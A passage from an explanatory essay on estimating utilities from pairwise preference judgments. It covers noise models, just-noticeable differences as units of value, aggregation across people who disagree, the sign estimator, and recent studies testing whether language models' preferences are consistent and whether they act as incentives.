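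The fitted utilities also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. Suppose a driver prefers B to A 75% of the time and D to A 99% of the time. D's utility lead over A is then 4.2 times B's with logistic noise, but 3.4 times with normal noise. Comparing B with D could show which is right, since the driver would prefer D 97% of the time under the logistic model and 95% under the normal model. But telling these rates apart would take several hundred repetitions of the comparison.

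Even with the correct noise model, the fitted difference in utility between two options measures only how reliably the judge chooses one over the other. Someone offered a choice of £10 or £11 will take £11 every time, so the fitted difference is very large, although the extra pound may matter little to that person.

Asking about trade-offs avoids some of these assumptions. Ge and colleagues show that an algorithm that chooses its own questions can find the weights efficiently, even from noise-free answers. With two features, it asks whether someone prefers a gain in comfort or a gain in grip, then adjusts the amounts after each answer. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, so seven answers narrow it to less than 1% of its original width. If answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question and uses the majority answer.

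A driver with an indifference band will call some of these trade-offs equivalent, which stops the halving. The engineer can instead look for the two points where the driver's answer switches between a preference and a tie. If the band is constant and utility is linear, the exact trade-off lies halfway between them. This gives the value of comfort in units of grip, which is often more useful than a utility difference with no natural unit.

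### Just-noticeable differences as units of value

The width of the indifference band can serve as a unit of utility, which depends on how finely the judge can discriminate. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just-noticeable differences be used to compare utility between people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, revived the idea using Luce's threshold model. If there are enough closely spaced options, all utilities that reproduce a person's choices with the same threshold δ agree on the number of whole δ-steps between any two options. If x is four to five steps above y, and y is one to two steps above z, then the person's preference for x over y is stronger than their preference for y over z.

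To extend this to several people, Argenziano and Gilboa add an axiom called Consistency. If only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when that person does, and is indifferent when that person cannot notice it. They prove that society must then rank outcomes by the sum

u₁/δ₁ + … + u_n/δ_n,

in which one noticeable step counts the same for everyone. This agrees with some common moral judgements. A disabled person may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a shop when another person would not, so the sum favours giving the nearer space to the disabled person. Likewise, a poor person probably notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does.

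The first objection to this unit is that how finely people notice differences doesn't measure how much they care about them. Suppose a professional test driver notices a change of one click on the suspension dial, while an ordinary buyer notices only changes of four clicks or more. Counting noticeable steps gives the same change four times as much weight for the professional as for the buyer, even if the buyer will spend years in the car.

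The size of a step is also partly a convention, because psychologists usually define it as the difference that a person detects 75% of the time. Suppose one driver always detects changes above one click and guesses below that. Another has logistic noise and detects a one-click change 75% of the time. Under the usual definition, both drivers have a step of one click and therefore equal weight. If the definition required 95% detection, the second driver's step would grow to 2.7 clicks, and their weight would fall to 37% of the first driver's. Argenziano and Gilboa also note that the shape of the utility within a step is arbitrary, so a difference of 1.2 steps can become larger than one of 1.8 steps under another utility that gives the same answers.

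A further problem is that taking one cent from each of many people could make one person rich without any of the others noticing. Argenziano and Gilboa's axiom does not require society to approve this, because it covers only changes to one person's goods. They also argue that such a scheme involves deception. Ng, who derived a similar result from a different axiom in 1975, replies that the two results are equivalent in substance and that both imply society should approve a transfer that makes one person noticeably better off and another unnoticeably worse off, if it has no other harmful effects.

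Ng also points out that Consistency is compelling only when people do not care about each other's goods and no public goods change. Replacing "goods" with "utility levels" in the axiom removes this restriction, but then choices alone no longer provide enough information.

A step is therefore a good unit for predicting when one judge will report a tie, if ties come from differences too small to notice. It is a much weaker basis for deciding whose preferences should count for more, because that decision needs an ethical assumption that no number of comparisons can test.

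### Averaging people who disagree

A utility fitted to many people's pooled answers, as in most reward models, need not be the average of their utilities. Suppose 70% of drivers prefer setting A to B by 1 on the logistic scale and 30% prefer B to A by 5. On average, B is better by 0.8. But the pooled drivers choose A

0.7 × L(1) + 0.3 × L(−5) ≈ 51.4%

of the time, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts A slightly ahead. If the minority preferred B by 50 instead of 5, the result would hardly change, because those drivers already choose B almost every time.

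Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* how this distorts a utility that is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences between options are normally distributed, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their answers. People with strong preferences count for less because their answers are more predictable.

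This can reverse a trade-off even when two equally large groups disagree. Suppose half of the drivers give comfort a weight of 4 and grip 0, and the other half give comfort 0 and grip 1. The average weights are 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the engineer asks separately about one extra unit of comfort and one extra unit of grip, the pooled drivers prefer the extra comfort 74% of the time and the extra grip 62% of the time. The fitted weights are 1.05 and 0.47, a ratio of only 2.2 to 1. Three extra units of grip then have a higher fitted utility than one extra unit of comfort, while their average utility is lower.

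A direct comparison of these two gains would reveal the error, because 51.5% of the drivers would choose the comfort. The sign estimator uses this kind of information by selecting the utility that agrees with as many individual answers as possible, regardless of how large the fitted differences are. Aouad and colleagues prove that it recovers the order of the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that each deviation is as likely as its opposite. Two equally large groups always satisfy this condition.

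The first example, where the drivers split 70% to 30%, does not satisfy this condition. The majority chooses A, so the sign estimator also ranks A first. The estimator corrects the uneven weighting of confident people, but it cannot detect a minority whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh the majority's.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied each simulated person's preferences between chatbot responses. The simulated people did not exactly satisfy the symmetry condition, but the sign estimator still did better than the ordinary fit. It reduced the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorted people into groups and fitted a utility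 to each group.

The improvement has drawbacks. Finding the utility that agrees with the most answers is computationally hard, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. For linear utilities, the error bound falls with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many answers. The estimator recovers the order of the options, or the direction of the weights, but not the size of the differences.

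The average also depends on a common scale. Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's answers contain the same amount of noise, so a person who answers more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. If that person is just more careful, the average gives their preferences too much weight.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human judges with language models, or fit utilities to a model's choices to estimate its values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility in dollars could explain a model's answers to two kinds of question in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for an item. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

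Suppose a model values one hotel room at $300 and another at $220, and both cost $200. The two offers would be equally attractive if the first room cost $80 more, so the second kind of question should give $80.

Every model failed the test of a single utility shared by the two kinds of question, even though the fit could give each item any value. The typical misfit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Clear reversals were less common. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question implied opposite preferences by more than sampling error.

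The order of the offers was therefore more stable than the dollar amounts. One number per offer may be adequate for choosing between offers, but an engineer should not put dollar amounts from different kinds of question on the same scale. Ford and colleagues did not test ordinary pairwise choices, and they had no human answers for comparison. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they represent.

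Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested pairwise choices by asking seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and had to pick one item each time.

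Suppose a single utility with the same noise in every comparison explains the choices. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five utilities, as if the model picked one of them at random before each answer. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single utility did.

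The result does not show that each model has several sets of values. Two of the orders fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B rank Denver third by population and the most common one ranks it 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact. Choices based on a single utility could also break the rule if some pairs were harder to compare than others, because the test assumes equal noise. Forcing a choice may add to the problem, because a model cannot report a tie when it rates two options equally.

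This means that one scalar can hide systematic disagreement between a model's answers. But 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task needed only one order. Gemma 4 31B needed one order for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. A developer therefore has to check each model on each task.

A fitted utility that predicts choices well may fail to predict other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The 28 utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

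The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. If the utilities worked as incentives, a model should write better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Three language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes, and they preferred the entry with the higher-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A larger utility gap between the two prizes did not increase this share.

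The models were able to write better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt directly urged the models to make an effort. Harmful prizes made the writing worse. The null result therefore did not come from judges missing differences in quality or from models ignoring the prize text altogether. The models may still have treated the prizes as fictional, and writing quality is only one kind of behaviour. Slama and colleagues, whose work Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that preferences did predict models' advice on donations.

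These utilities can be used to predict further choices of the same kind. They do not measure how much effort a model would put into achieving an outcome, so treating them as the strength of a goal would be a mistake.

### When one scalar is good enough

The argument for fitting a single utility is that most applications only need to choose an option, and small inconsistencies rarely change which option is best. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin et al., 2026) provides practical support. A person comments on experimental results in ordinary language, and a language model turns the comments into pairwise preferences. The algorithm fits one Gaussian-process utility to these preferences, treating inconsistent labels as noise, and uses it to choose the next experiments.

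LILO did better than both standard preferential optimisation and methods that let a language model choose the experiments alone. The test problems included vehicle safety, indoor temperature and the design of neural networks. The advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. But the researchers defined a utility for each simulated person in advance, so there was always a single utility that matched that person's preferences. The results show that fitting one utility can work despite errors in translating a consistent person's comments, but they don't show that one utility can represent a group that disagrees.

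A single utility is also easier to estimate. Aouad and colleagues found that dividing people into two groups improved on the pooled fit, but performance fell with three or five groups. One likely reason is that each group had less data. A second utility estimated from a driver's two dozen answers would probably fit the driver's mistakes.

An engineer with more answers can test the simplification as Chawla and colleagues did, by holding out every answer about some pairs and checking whether adding a second utility predicts those answers better. If it does not, one scalar is a reasonable summary for ranking options. Deciding how much of one quantity to trade for another, such as money for comfort, needs a separate check. The engineer should ask the driver to compare settings with their prices attached, because a utility fitted to settings alone contains no information about money.
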